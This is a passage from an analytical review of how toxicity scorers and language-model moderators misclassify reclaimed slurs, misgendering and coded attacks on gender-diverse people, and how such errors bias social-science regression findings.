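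QueerReclaimLex measures false positives in one kind of language and contains no comparable sentences by people who list "she" or "he". Whether those false positives produce an error gap between pronoun groups depends on how often each group uses that language. The share of highly toxic tweets was 3.5 percentage points higher for "he/they/xe" users than for "she" users. Reclaimed slurs may well explain part of this gap, but a rough calculation suggests that they can't explain all of it, and other kinds of wording probably contribute too. If Detoxify wrongly marks 48 per cent of harmless tweets with slurs, about 7 in every 100 tweets by "he/they/xe" users would have to be of this kind to account for the whole gap, even if "she" users never wrote any. That would be half of all the group's tweets with profanity.

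### Telling a language model who wrote the text

A language model, unlike Perspective or Detoxify, can receive information about the author along with the text. Dorn and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. The plain prompt contained the definition of harm and the sentence. A second version added a statement that an ingroup or outgroup member had written it. A third also included four examples, each with a score and an explanation.

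For ingroup authors, the bare statement made little difference. LLaMA 2's precision was 0.19 without it and 0.18 with it. The worked examples raised precision to 0.40, but recall fell from 0.90 to 0.78. By the same calculation as before, the false positive rate dropped from about 70 to about 21 per cent, a large improvement for four examples. GPT-3.5's precision rose less, from 0.18 to 0.31. Mistral's precision rose from 0.24 to 0.32, but its recall fell from 0.65 to 0.28, so it mostly marked fewer sentences as harmful.

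GPT-3.5 caught 80 per cent of outgroup authors' harmful sentences when the prompt only named the author's group, but 53 per cent when it also contained the examples. A researcher who adopted a prompt with the examples would have to check the model's accuracy for both ingroup and outgroup authors.

The models' scores also depended more on the slur itself than the annotators' labels did. Which of the eight words a sentence contained explained at least 19 per cent of the variation in each model's scores with the plain prompt, but no more than 5 per cent of the variation in the annotators' labels. The scores depended less on the word when the prompt gave more context.

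These three models date from 2023, but newer ones have not clearly solved the problem. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general language models and four moderation systems, with Perspective as a baseline. They used the 300 posts that Chance, Pattichis and colleagues collected, each containing one of three slurs (one against Black people, one against gay people and one against women). The systems' agreement with the majority of community annotators was low, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30 across the three slurs. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for 59 per cent of the posts, and only two systems did better. WildGuard, a moderation system designed for requests to chatbots, marked every reclaimed use as harmful.

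Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3.1 worse. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved its F1 score from 0.45 to 0.64 when its policy explicitly allowed reclaimed language. It improved largely by becoming more lenient in general. The average probability it gave for a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Definitions also led the models to repeat the prompt's vocabulary in their explanations, whichever answer they gave.

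The general models in this audit date from 2024 or earlier, so it does not show how the best models at the end of 2026 perform. The majority vote it uses as a standard is also unreliable, because the annotators barely agreed on which uses were reclaimed. A slightly different panel might have voted the other way, so no system can agree closely with the majority vote.

A prompt can name the author's group only if someone knows it. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, try to infer it. A language model estimates from a tweet and the user's profile how likely the user is to be LGBTQ+, and a second model learns to predict these estimates. A third model then combines what the second has learned with features from a hate speech model to detect reclaimed slurs. Such a system would help least where people hide their identity for safety, and many people would not want software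 to guess it.

If a scorer uses profiles and gives lower toxicity scores when it finds signs of an LGBTQ+ author, a user's pronouns can directly lower the score. Social scientists who compare pronoun groups would then partly measure how the scorer treats each group. A text-only scorer may make more errors, but it gives the same sentence the same score in every group.

### How much ratings depend on the rater

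Dorn and colleagues let gender-diverse people decide what is harmful. Whether that changes what counts as harmful depends on how differently other people would have judged. In a survey by Kumar and colleagues, five participants rated each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. Participants disagreed in some way about 85 per cent of the comments, and only half agreed that a comment was toxic when its Perspective score indicated a 90 per cent probability of toxicity. Kumar and colleagues deliberately included many comments with middling scores, so disagreement would be lower in an ordinary sample.

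LGBTQ+ participants' odds of rating a comment toxic were 1.64 times those of other participants, with other characteristics held constant. If other participants rated 30 per cent of comments toxic, LGBTQ+ participants would rate about 41 per cent toxic. A panel of LGBTQ+ raters may therefore accept reclaimed slurs but still rate more of the other comments toxic than other raters would.

Goyal and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw found a much smaller difference. They had three pools of raters judge the same 25,500 news comments: LGBTQ people, African Americans, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave every comment five ratings. The LGBTQ pool's odds of choosing a more toxic rating were about 1.04 times those of the control pool, which would raise a 30 per cent chance to about 31 per cent. The odds ratio was higher for identity attacks, at about 1.10. African American raters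 did not differ significantly from the control pool on toxicity, and they were slightly less likely to call a comment an insult.

Two pools of raters can differ little on average but more on particular comments. For 12.5 per cent of the comments, the mean ratings of the LGBTQ and control pools differed by at least one point on a four-point scale, in both directions. Of these comments, 71 per cent mentioned an identity, compared with 49 per cent of the comments on which the pools' averages matched. Some of these differences are due to chance, because two panels of five drawn from the same population would also sometimes differ by a point.

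One likely reason for the gap between 1.64 and 1.04 is that Goyal and colleagues gave raters Jigsaw's definition of toxicity and admitted only those who reached 75 per cent accuracy on 50 screening questions, whereas Kumar and colleagues wanted participants' own views. Screening helps produce consistent labels, but it removes people who understand toxicity differently, which makes disagreement harder to study. Neither study reports results for transgender or non-binary raters separately, and most raters in the LGBTQ pools may be neither.

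How offensive people find a post can depend more on their beliefs than on their identity. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about their attitudes. The more strongly people endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.57). Black participants rated these posts as only somewhat more offensive than white participants did (a difference of 0.3 standard deviations), and the two groups did not differ significantly on posts in African American English. In a second study with 571 posts, conservative raters found posts containing a reclaimed racial slur significantly more racist than other raters did.

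Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with different people's ratings of how racist the posts were. The scores correlated at 0.29 with ratings by people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with ratings by people low in them. Both correlations are weak, and the difference between them falls just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). About 1 per cent of the 641 participants were non-binary, too few for any conclusion about them, and the study did not examine anti-LGBTQ language. The general point that a rater's demographic group is a poor substitute for knowing what the rater thinks still applies.

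### Averaging, deferring or keeping the disagreement

Researchers who label texts for a study can average the public's judgements, defer to the group concerned or keep the disagreement in the data, and each approach measures something slightly different.

Averaging raters' judgements suits a study of how hostile a forum seems to its ordinary readers. It is close to what Jigsaw's labels were meant to capture, other researchers can repeat it, and nobody has to decide who belongs to which group. But small groups have little influence on the average. If 1 per cent of raters are non-binary, about 95 per cent of randomly drawn panels of five include no non-binary person. If a trans woman jokingly calls herself by a slur, most outsiders may find the post toxic. The average would then correctly predict how strangers react but misdescribe what she did. In a comparison between pronoun groups, such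 labels could contain the same error that researchers want to find in the scorer.

The case for deferring to gender-diverse raters is that they are more likely to recognise both in-jokes and veiled insults, and that they are the people hurt by hostile posts and wrongful removals. But members of a group rarely all agree. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues had six LGBTQIA+ annotators judge 100 posts containing a slur for gay men, though some posts used the word in its British sense of "cigarette". Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, was 0.27 on whether the slur was derogatory, 0.17 on whether to report the post as hate speech if an ingroup author wrote it, and 0.07 on the type of reclamation.

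This is far less agreement than Dorn and colleagues report, even though both teams recruited through Queer in AI. Chance and colleagues kept the disputed posts, gave no training and asked annotators for their own preferences, whereas Dorn and colleagues gave annotators a detailed definition. Much of the apparent consensus in QueerReclaimLex may therefore come from the instructions its annotators received.

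Deference runs into a different difficulty when nobody knows who wrote a post. The sentence about intergenerational friendships could come from someone in the group or from someone mocking it. Suppose a share *q* of the people who post such sentences are ingroup authors. Using the averages from QueerReclaimLex, the probability that a post is harmful is

0.155*q* + 0.824(1 − *q*).

This is 0.22 if nine in ten authors are in the group and 0.49 if half of them are. The annotators can supply the two numbers from their expertise, but the answer for an anonymous post depends mostly on *q*. That depends on who uses the word online, which the annotators have no special way of knowing.

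Chance and colleagues find some support across their three slurs for the idea that Perspective resolves this uncertainty by treating every author as an outsider, but the slur against Black people accounts for that result. On average, Perspective's identity attack score was 0.22 away from the share of annotators who would report a post by an outgroup author, and 0.30 away from the share who would report one by an ingroup author. For the anti-gay slur, the two distances were 0.30 and 0.31, so Perspective fitted both assumptions about equally badly.

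Sap and colleagues recommend keeping the disagreement among raters, for example by predicting the distribution of ratings instead of a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues' results support this. Choosing a separate Perspective threshold for each person improved accuracy by 86 per cent on average, while choosing one for each demographic group improved it by 22 per cent. Most of the variation evidently lies between individuals, and averaging over either the public or one community discards it.

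Representing disagreement among annotators requires more ratings per sentence than most datasets have. In QueerReclaimLex, a sentence that one annotator calls harmful (1) and the other harmless (0) has the same average, 0.5, as a sentence that both call uncertain. Reporting the two ratings separately preserves this difference, but two ratings are too few to estimate how a larger community would divide. A moderator must still remove a post or leave it up, and a study that reports one toxicity rate per group needs a rule for split votes.

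Researchers comparing pronoun groups would learn most by collecting toxicity labels from both the general public and gender-diverse raters, and reporting the comparison separately for each set of labels. If the public rates non-binary users' tweets as more toxic but gender-diverse raters do not, the result describes how strangers receive their language. Showing raters the tweet author's profile would help them recognise reclaimed slurs, but it could also lead them to judge the tweet by the author's pronouns instead of its words. Researchers could measure how much the profile changes the labels by showing it to a random half of the raters in each panel.

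## Attacks on gender-diverse people that the scorers miss

Under a YouTube video about Chaz Bono, a trans man, someone commented "It's a she!!" Perspective API gave the comment a toxicity score below 0.75, so a study with that threshold would count it as harmless. The comment misgenders Bono without using a rude word. People can also attack someone politely by using a former name, or by calmly denying that non-binary people exist. If readers would call such a text toxic, the low score is a false negative.

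### Why abuse in ordinary words scores low

Swear words are the easiest sign of toxicity for a scorer to learn. Kumar and colleagues examined the 200 comments whose Perspective scores differed most from their survey participants' ratings. Of the 100 that Perspective scored too high, 82 contained profanity that did not bother the participants, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scored 0.83. Of the 100 that it scored too low, 39 were attacks on minorities, women or LGBTQ+ people. Because these are extreme cases, the counts don't show how common such errors are overall.

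Toxicity scorers can miss misogyny as well as attacks on transgender people. Strathern and Pfeffer (2022), in *Identifying Different Layers of Online Misogyny*, coded 5,000 widely shared tweets that mentioned the actress Amber Heard. Perspective missed much of the misogyny, especially when people expressed it through insinuation or doubt without swearing.

The training labels may also be low. If most raters read "there are only two genders" as an opinion, few will call it toxic, and a low score will correctly predict their judgement, though gender-diverse raters might judge it differently. In *Queering the Audits* (2026), four workshop participants raised the opposite worry, that annotators unfamiliar with queer culture label drag performances and queer health discussions as harmful. This is a concern rather than a measurement, but raters who know little about a community could plausibly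 make both mistakes.

Better labels can't make a scorer detect misgendering reliably if it receives only the text. "It's a she!!" is a correct statement about some people but an insult to Bono, so scoring it requires information about the target, just as scoring a reclaimed slur requires information about the author's identity.

### Misgendering and former names

In *MisgenderMender*, Hossain, Dev and Singh (2024) tested how well existing systems detect misgendering. They collected 3,790 texts about 30 public figures, ten listed as non-binary people, ten as trans men and ten as trans women. Three crowd workers judged each text after reading the person's pronouns, gender and former name. The researchers then compared two Perspective scores, each with a threshold of 0.75, with a simple word rule and with several language models that received the same personal details as the crowd workers.

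The table shows results for posts on X (formerly Twitter) and comments on YouTube. The shares of other texts that were marked are calculated from the published precision and text counts.

| Method | Misgendering caught, X | Other posts marked, X | Misgendering caught, YouTube | Other comments marked, YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, toxicity | 2.5% | 1% | 3.5% | 3% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 43.2% | 17% | 26.6% | 17% |
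| Any wrong pronoun, gendered word or former name | 96.3% | 24% | 93.9% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 5% | 90.6% | 6% |

On YouTube, Perspective's toxicity score flagged misgendering comments hardly more often than other comments about the same people. Hossain and colleagues report that it caught misgendering only when the text was also toxic in some other way. Perspective flagged none of the 263 sentences in their dataset in which language models misgender someone, including a polite one that calls the actor Elliot Page by part of his former name and describes him as grateful to "her" mother.

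The crowd workers judged whether a text misgendered someone, not whether it was toxic, so the miss rate of 97.5 per cent for misgendering on X is not a false negative rate for toxicity. Some writers will have misgendered someone by mistake or because they didn't know the person's pronouns. One tweet in the dataset says that Ezra Miller, who uses "they", would make a decent Flash if "he" behaved better. Researchers would need toxicity labels for the same texts to find out how many of the misses are errors.

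The word rule catches nearly every case because misgendering requires a wrong word, but it also flags many harmless texts in which the word refers to someone else. GPT-4 made fewer such mistakes, though it flagged a tweet that merely quoted a sentence about Page's transition. Neither method would work for most users unless the platform recorded their pronouns and former names. More than three quarters of the 33 gender-diverse people whom Hossain and colleagues surveyed wanted automatic detection, but some feared that these records could expose people or help others to target them, and that a system that flagged too much would censor posts about gender-diverse people.

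### Denial and coded insults

Arguments that trans women are men often appear in posts about women's safety or sport. Lu and Jurgens (2022) tried to detect such arguments on Twitter in *The subtle language of exclusion*. One of their examples contains no insult apart from the word "men". The writer jokes that the ethics of fancy shoes would get more rigorous research than "men in women's sports" did.

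Lu and Jurgens started with a list of accounts that trans women and activists had compiled for blocking. Critics call the people who run such accounts trans-exclusionary radical feminists, but many of those people reject the label and call themselves "gender critical". The researchers trained a language model to distinguish these accounts' tweets about gender from those of other users, including trans people and their supporters. The model flagged 92 per cent of the listed accounts' tweets about gender, but also about 45 per cent of other users'. If a fifth of the tweets in a discussion of gender came from the listed accounts, about two thirds of the flagged tweets would come from other users.

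These labels depended on who wrote a tweet rather than on its content, so they don't measure toxicity. A model that Lu and Jurgens trained on tweets hand-labelled for this kind of rhetoric reached an F1 score of 0.68. A model that identified whole accounts did much better, with an F1 score of 0.93, partly because it also used information about whom each user followed.

People can also replace the name of a group with a dogwhistle, a coded expression that insiders understand and others may overlook. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) tests how Perspective scores such terms. The researchers filled the gap in each of 237 hateful sentence templates with plain group names, slurs or coded terms, producing 7,665 sentences. Those with coded terms had the lowest average toxicity scores, whether the terms were transphobic, racist or antisemitic.

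The scorer's failure to recognize coded terms probably explains only part of the drop in scores. A plain group name can raise a score, as "transgender" did in harmless sentences scored by early versions of Perspective, and replacing the name with a coded term removes that increase. The weight Perspective gives to group names therefore helps it catch open attacks, although it also causes false positives on harmless sentences. Only the group's name is coded in the templates, and the rest is openly hostile, so a post that is coded throughout would probably score even lower. Some transphobic codes never reach the scorer because people put them in screen names and profiles, often as emojis.

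### An audit of five moderation services

*Lost in Moderation* provides the broadest evidence on missed attacks. It tested Perspective and services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google with more than five million queries between March and August 2024. Its three experiments measured performance by group, the effect of swapping identity terms, and how much single words contributed to wrong decisions.

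In the first experiment, the auditors used texts from four datasets. People had labelled the texts as hateful or not, though software did part of the labelling for one dataset. ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences that demean a group without slurs. Civil Comments is the collection of news comments that Borkan and colleagues described. HateXplain contains short, explicit posts, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains posts that imply stereotypes. The auditors balanced hateful and harmless texts. They used the highest of several category scores from each service, so the results for Perspective do not describe its toxicity score alone.

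The table gives false positive and false negative rates for two datasets. The last two columns show the pinned AUC on ToxiGen. Pinned AUC measures how well a service ranks hateful texts above harmless ones when half of the texts concern a particular group.

| Service | FPR, ToxiGen | FNR, ToxiGen | FPR, Civil Comments | FNR, Civil Comments | Pinned AUC, LGBTQIA+ | Pinned AUC, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
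| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% | 73% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 17.1% | 25.6% | 86% | 82% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% | 69% | 86% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 28.1% | 49% | 71% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 1.8% | 57% | 76% |

Perspective missed three quarters of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, which is machine-written, more than any other service did. It missed a fifth of those in Civil Comments. It also missed 55 per cent of those in SBIC, so it has trouble with implied hate in text written by people too. OpenAI's miss rate on ToxiGen may be a misprint. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, OpenAI's two error rates imply an accuracy of about 81 per cent, but the audit reports 70.3 per cent.

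Compared with ToxiGen, Civil Comments probably makes Perspective look better than it is, because Jigsaw published the dataset and may well have trained Perspective on it. The auditors' overall results on both datasets also include only texts on which all annotators agreed, which leaves out the hardest cases.

The pinned AUC understates differences between groups. To calculate it, the auditors combined texts about one group with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset. A random hateful text and a random harmless text from this mixture can each come from either half, which gives four equally likely combinations. With balanced data, the measure is therefore roughly

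pinned AUC = ¼ (subgroup AUC + BPSN AUC + BNSP AUC + overall AUC).

Perspective's overall AUC on ToxiGen, one of the measure's four terms, was 82.9 per cent. The other three terms must therefore average about 70 per cent for LGBTQIA+ people and about 92 per cent for women, a wider gap than the published 73 and 90 per cent. The measure doesn't show which of the three terms is low for LGBTQIA+ people. Perspective may score harmless texts about them too high, hateful ones too low, or both.

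The group results in the audit's tables are pinned AUCs, so they cannot establish one of its main conclusions, that all five services miss implicit hate, especially when it targets LGBTQIA+ people. Where the auditors discuss missed hate by group, they name disabled, Asian and Latinx people. Perspective's gap between LGBTQIA+ people and women was also smaller on Civil Comments (86 against 94 per cent) and absent on HateXplain (89 per cent for both). The ToxiGen figures are based on 480 texts about LGBTQIA+ people and 202 about women.

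"LGBTQIA+" also combines sexual orientation with gender identity, so none of these figures isolates attacks on transgender or non-binary people.

### Swapped terms and single words

In the second experiment, the auditors replaced terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones and compared the scores. They used 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs based on HateXplain posts. LGBTQIA+ terms raised the scores more than terms for any other group, for every service and in both sets of pairs. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than the same sentences with "straight", while the broader label "LGBTQ+" added only 0.05.

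The auditors also swapped "trans" for "straight", which compares a gender identity with a sexual orientation. The opposite of "trans" is "cisgender", and many trans people are straight. The list has no non-binary term.

In the third experiment, the auditors looked for the words that led to wrong decisions. They masked words in misclassified texts in many combinations and estimated each word's contribution from the changes in the score. In the harmless ToxiGen texts that Perspective wrongly flagged, "queer" and "black" were among the words that raised the score most. In the hateful texts it missed, words such as "lucky" and "protect" lowered the score.

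Two of the auditors then read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives from all the services. They attributed 24 per cent of Perspective's misses to implied hate, 8 per cent to unusual names for the target and 8 per cent to positive words. They disagreed with the dataset's label in 11 per cent of the misses and were unsure about another 12 per cent. If the same proportions hold for ToxiGen, doubtful labels explain little of Perspective's miss rate there, because leaving out those doubtful cases would lower it only from 75 to about 70 per cent.

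### Accuracy on transgender targets

On HateCheck's cases about trans people, Perspective was 80.8 per cent accurate, while two classifiers that Röttger and colleagues trained each reached 69 per cent. SiftNinja, another commercial service, reached 26 per cent, largely because it caught only 9 per cent of hateful cases across all groups.

Perspective's similar accuracy across target groups was measured mostly on blunt hostility. It caught 98.6 per cent of statements such as "I hate [group]" and 85 per cent of less direct ones such as "I'd rather die than date [group]". None of HateCheck's 29 tests covers misgendering or the use of someone's former name, and Röttger and colleagues left out kinds of speech that some people consider hateful and others don't. Perspective may therefore be as good at recognising "I hate trans people" as "I hate Muslims" and still miss the attacks that only trans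 people receive.

HateCheck also shows both errors in a single scorer. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective's identity attack score flagged 66.0 per cent of the sentences that use a slur hatefully and 71.6 per cent of those that reclaim one. The two sets contain different mixes of slurs, so the higher rate for reclaimed slurs may not mean much. But at these rates, a community that reclaims slurs would have many of its harmless posts flagged, while about a third of the hateful ones would be missed.

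### What a different threshold can do

A lower threshold would catch more of these attacks but also produce more false positives. How much a researcher gains by lowering it depends on how well the scorer ranks attacks above other texts.

On ToxiGen, Perspective marked only a quarter of the hateful texts, but it ranked hateful texts above harmless ones fairly well, with an AUC of 82.9 per cent, so a lower threshold would have caught many more. The table estimates the trade-off in a collection where 2 per cent of texts are hateful. The first row uses the error rates from the audit. The other rows assume that the scores of hateful and harmless texts, suitably rescaled, follow bell curves of equal width that produce the same AUC. This model is rough. For the first row, it would give a catch rate of 18 per cent instead of 24.6.

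| Threshold | Hateful texts caught | Harmless texts marked | All texts marked | Marked texts that are hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the audit | 24.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 29% |
| Lower | 52% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Lower still | 75% | 25% | 26% | 6% |

Tripling the share of attacks caught would raise the share of texts marked from 1.7 to 26 per cent, and nearly all of the marked texts would be harmless. The threshold in the first row gives a total close to the true 2 per cent only because it marks nearly as many harmless texts as it misses attacks, and most of the texts it marks are harmless.

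The best threshold also differs between kinds of text. On HateXplain, Perspective wrongly flagged 42.3 per cent of harmless posts and missed 20.6 per cent of hateful ones. A researcher might therefore want to raise the threshold for HateXplain and lower it for ToxiGen. A collection of tweets by and to gender-diverse people may contain both explicit and implied language, and a single threshold has to work for both.

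No threshold can catch an attack without also catching every harmless text that scores higher. Any threshold low enough to flag "It's a she!!" would also flag "holy shit, you are perfect!", which scores 0.83. The replies that people with non-binary pronouns receive may include both swearing from friends and calm attacks from strangers. A scorer could overrate the swearing and underrate the attacks, so the average score might look about right even if many individual scores were wrong. Researchers could check for this by labelling a random sample of replies from across the whole range of scores, with information about each recipient's pronouns.

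## What happens when the score is a study's outcome variable

Social scientists who use toxicity as an outcome variable usually put it into a regression, a statistical model that estimates how an outcome differs between groups while holding other variables constant. Suppose that the toxicity score *S* of a text equals its true toxicity *T* plus an error *e*:

*S* = *T* + *e*.

"True" here means whatever human labels of the researchers' choice would give. If the study compares two groups of authors, A and B, the regression estimates

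(average *T* in B − average *T* in A) + (average *e* in B − average *e* in A).

The bracket with *T* is the real difference between the groups, and the bracket with *e* is the difference in the scorer's errors. Researchers see only the sum. If the errors are random, they average out to about the same value in both groups. The estimate is then right on average but less precise, and a larger sample makes up for the lost precision. If the errors depend on the group, a case of systematic misclassification, their difference stays in the estimate however large the sample is.

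In the earlier invented example, 2 per cent of tweets are truly toxic in both groups, but false positives raise B's measured share to 3.36 per cent, compared with 1.89 per cent for A. With 1,000 independent tweets per group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 2.9 percentage points. With 100,000 tweets per group, it runs from about 1.3 to 1.6. Both intervals exclude the true difference, which is zero, and collecting more tweets narrows the interval without removing the bias.

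The same errors can reverse a result. If 3 per cent of A's tweets were toxic instead of 2, A's measured share would be 2.59 per cent, still below B's. A study would report that B's tweets are 30 per cent more likely to be toxic than A's, when A's are really 50 per cent more likely to be toxic than B's.

When a study uses a threshold to turn scores into a yes-or-no outcome, even random errors shrink the measured difference between groups, as the formula for measured toxic shares implies. Logistic regression, the usual model for such outcomes, also understates the difference in a simple comparison of two groups.

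Errors in a score can exaggerate an effect as well as hide it, so a significant result can still be misleading. Researchers often conclude that errors can only hide effects, which TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) call a misconception in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*. That conclusion holds for an ordinary linear regression with one explanatory variable and random errors. With several explanatory variables, or in a logistic regression, random errors can also exaggerate an effect, and systematic errors can push an estimate in any direction.

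### Likes and toxicity in 448,000 news comments

TeBlunthuis and colleagues used Perspective and 448,000 comments from the dataset that Borkan and colleagues describe to demonstrate the problem. They treated the majority view of the human raters as the truth. Perspective agreed with it for 92 per cent of the comments, and its F1 score was 0.79. But it wrongly marked comments as toxic more often if they mentioned race or ethnicity, and the correlation between the errors and such mentions was 0.121.

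They then ran the same logistic regression twice, once with Perspective's classifications as the outcome and once with the human labels. The explanatory variables were the number of likes a comment received, whether it mentioned race or ethnicity, and the interaction of the two. Comments with more likes were slightly less likely to be classified as toxic by Perspective, but this relationship was undetectable with the human labels. A researcher who had only the scores would have reported an artifact of the scorer as a finding about how readers reward civility.

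The errors were barely related to likes, with a correlation of 0.007. But in a sample of 448,000, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.0015, so 0.007 is more than four standard errors from zero. A relationship far too weak to matter to a moderator can therefore produce a statistically significant result.

This example concerns race and ethnicity rather than gender, and the comments are about a group rather than by its members. It shows that a scorer with good overall accuracy can produce a false finding, but it gives no estimate of the error for non-binary authors. News comments also suit Perspective, which Jigsaw may have trained on this dataset. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on congressional tweets in which Perspective's F1 score for political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

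TeBlunthuis and colleagues ran simulations in which they set the true effects. Their classifier was 73 per cent accurate, and its errors correlated at 0.1 with one explanatory variable, about as strongly as Perspective's errors correlated with mentions of race. The uncorrected regression was badly wrong, and it was also wrong, though less so, when the errors were random.

Few researchers correct for misclassification. TeBlunthuis and colleagues reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers. In 40 per cent of the studies, the classifier was used to measure an outcome variable. Most studies (85 per cent) reported a measure of accuracy such as precision or recall, but only 19 per cent mentioned that their classifier misclassified texts, and one corrected its results for error. The review covers classifiers for toxicity, news topics and other subjects, and practice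 may have improved since 2021.

### Comparing authors by gender

When a study compares groups of authors, the error in the comparison is the difference between how far the scorer misjudges each group's writing. Dorn and colleagues' statement that non-binary groups post more toxic messages may therefore be wrong, because it is about people's behaviour and nobody checked the scores. Their other inference, that automated moderation would flag more of these users' tweets, is much safer because it is about what a scorer does. It holds for Detoxify even if every additional flag is a mistake.

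Adding control variables to the regression helps only if they capture the source of the error. Controlling for a tweet's subject would remove errors caused by the subject but not those caused by a joking style. Some controls also remove part of the real difference in toxicity. For example, holding the number of slurs constant removes differences due to hateful uses of slurs along with those due to friendly uses.

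Checking the results with a second scorer is also weak evidence that they are right. In *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024), a study of how removing toxic tweets affects online discussion, scores from Perspective and Detoxify correlated at 0.85. Both systems were trained on Jigsaw's labels, so they may agree partly because they overrate the same tweets. If so, a false gap between pronoun groups would appear with either one.

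### Measuring abuse received

When researchers measure the abuse that people receive, the usual danger is that the scorer misses more of the abuse sent to one group. Suppose that 6 per cent of replies to trans users are abusive and 3 per cent of replies to other users. If the scorer catches 30 per cent of the abuse of trans users and 60 per cent of the rest, and makes no false positives, the measured shares are

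0.30 × 6% = 1.8% and 0.60 × 3% = 1.8%.

The study would find no difference, although trans users receive twice as much abuse.

The numbers are invented, but such a gap in detection could easily arise. In a test by Hossain and colleagues, Perspective's toxicity score detected 2.5 per cent of misgendering posts on X. If it detected 60 per cent of ordinary insults and 2.5 per cent of abusive misgendering, it would detect about 31 per cent of the abuse sent to someone who received equal amounts of each.

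*Characterizing Twitter Users Who Engage in Adversarial Interactions against Political Candidates* (2020) uses Perspective scores of replies to approximate hostility towards candidates. The study acknowledges that Perspective may miss some forms of hostility, and reports that its trends hold at different thresholds. Varying the threshold is a sensible check on an arbitrary cut-off, but it would not make a comparison between trans candidates and others reliable, because a polite reply that misgenders someone may score below every threshold a researcher would try.

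Dorn and colleagues conclude from Detoxify scores that non-binary users receive more toxic replies. Detoxify can score friendly replies as toxic and can miss attacks, so the true difference could be larger than the measured one, smaller or absent.

Errors can also depend on how much text people receive. Xu and colleagues combined all the replies to a user into one text before scoring it with Perspective, and found that toxicity fell as interaction increased. If they sent the combined text in a single request, Perspective would have scored only the first 501 characters, less than two full-length tweets. The score for a user who received hundreds of replies would then depend on a few of them. They warn in one sentence that Perspective has limitations and potential biases, but describe no correction.

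In *Beyond the Binary*, Talas, Leigh and Hutchings studied 17 million posts on a forum known for harassing trans people. The posts average more than 1,000 characters, so Perspective would process at most half of a typical one. Three annotators labelled 1,491 posts, and the researchers trained their own classifiers to detect abuse, doxxing (publishing someone's personal information), calls for harassment and posts about trans people. According to these classifiers, posts about trans people are significantly more likely to contain the other three kinds of content.

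This approach is better suited to the forum than a general scorer, but the finding still compares one classifier's output with another's. If the classifiers for abuse and for trans targets both react to the same transphobic words, they will make mistakes on the same posts, and the relationship between the two will look stronger than it is. Using only the hand-labelled posts would avoid this problem but give a less precise answer.

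Researchers can also measure hostility to trans people without scoring how rude a text is. *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025) sorts content into pro-trans, anti-trans and neutral, using a language model given definitions of the categories and examples labelled by trans and non-binary annotators. A polite denial that trans women are women can count as anti-trans in such a scheme. The model will still make errors, which researchers would also have to check when comparing groups.

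### Before and after a policy or an event

Some errors disappear when researchers compare people with themselves. Suppose that the scorer overrates user *i* by the same amount *e<sub>i</sub>* at all times, perhaps because the user swears a lot in jest. The change in the user's score is then

(*T*<sub>after</sub> + *e<sub>i</sub>*) − (*T*<sub>before</sub> + *e<sub>i</sub>*) = *T*<sub>after</sub> − *T*<sub>before</sub>.

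A regression with user fixed effects, which gives each user a separate baseline, removes the constant error in this way.

*Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) uses Detoxify to study users after Reddit banned a large number of forums. For users who stayed, it compares scores from before and after the ban, which cancels any error that stays constant over time. It also compares users who left with users who stayed, and any difference in Detoxify's errors between these two groups remains in the result.

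Subtraction works less well once a threshold has turned scores into yes-or-no labels. In the earlier example, 6 per cent of replies were abusive for trans users and 3 per cent for others. If a new rule lowers both shares by 2 percentage points, to 4 and 1 per cent, and detection rates stay the same, the measured share falls from 1.8 to 1.2 per cent for trans users and from 1.8 to 0.6 per cent for others. The rule then appears to have helped the others twice as much, even though the scorer's error rates did not change. Percentage changes are correct here (a fall of one third for trans users and two thirds for others), but they would not be if the scorer also produced false positives.

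Fixed effects fail when a person's writing changes. Someone who comes out as non-binary may start to write about gender, joke in the style of new friends, or quote the abuse they now receive. If the scorer's false positive rate for this person's tweets rises from 0.5 to 2 per cent, the measured toxic share rises from 1.89 to 3.36 per cent, even if the true share stays at 2 per cent. These are the figures for groups A and B above, applied to one person at two times. A study with user fixed effects would report that people become more toxic after coming out. Joining a community with its own slang could have the same effect.

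The replies may change too. If strangers used to call someone an idiot and now misgender them, the toxicity score can fall even as the abuse gets worse.

Public events can also change what people write about. *Exploring Gender-Based Toxic Speech on Twitter in Context of the #MeToo movement* (2023) labels tweets by women and men as toxic against the opposite gender if they refer to a man or woman and pass cut-offs for negative sentiment, anger and Perspective's severe toxicity score. A woman's tweet about what a man did to her could well meet all these conditions without attacking men. If a movement against sexual harassment leads more women to describe such experiences, a before-and-after comparison based on these labels could show a rise in hostility towards men that did not happen.

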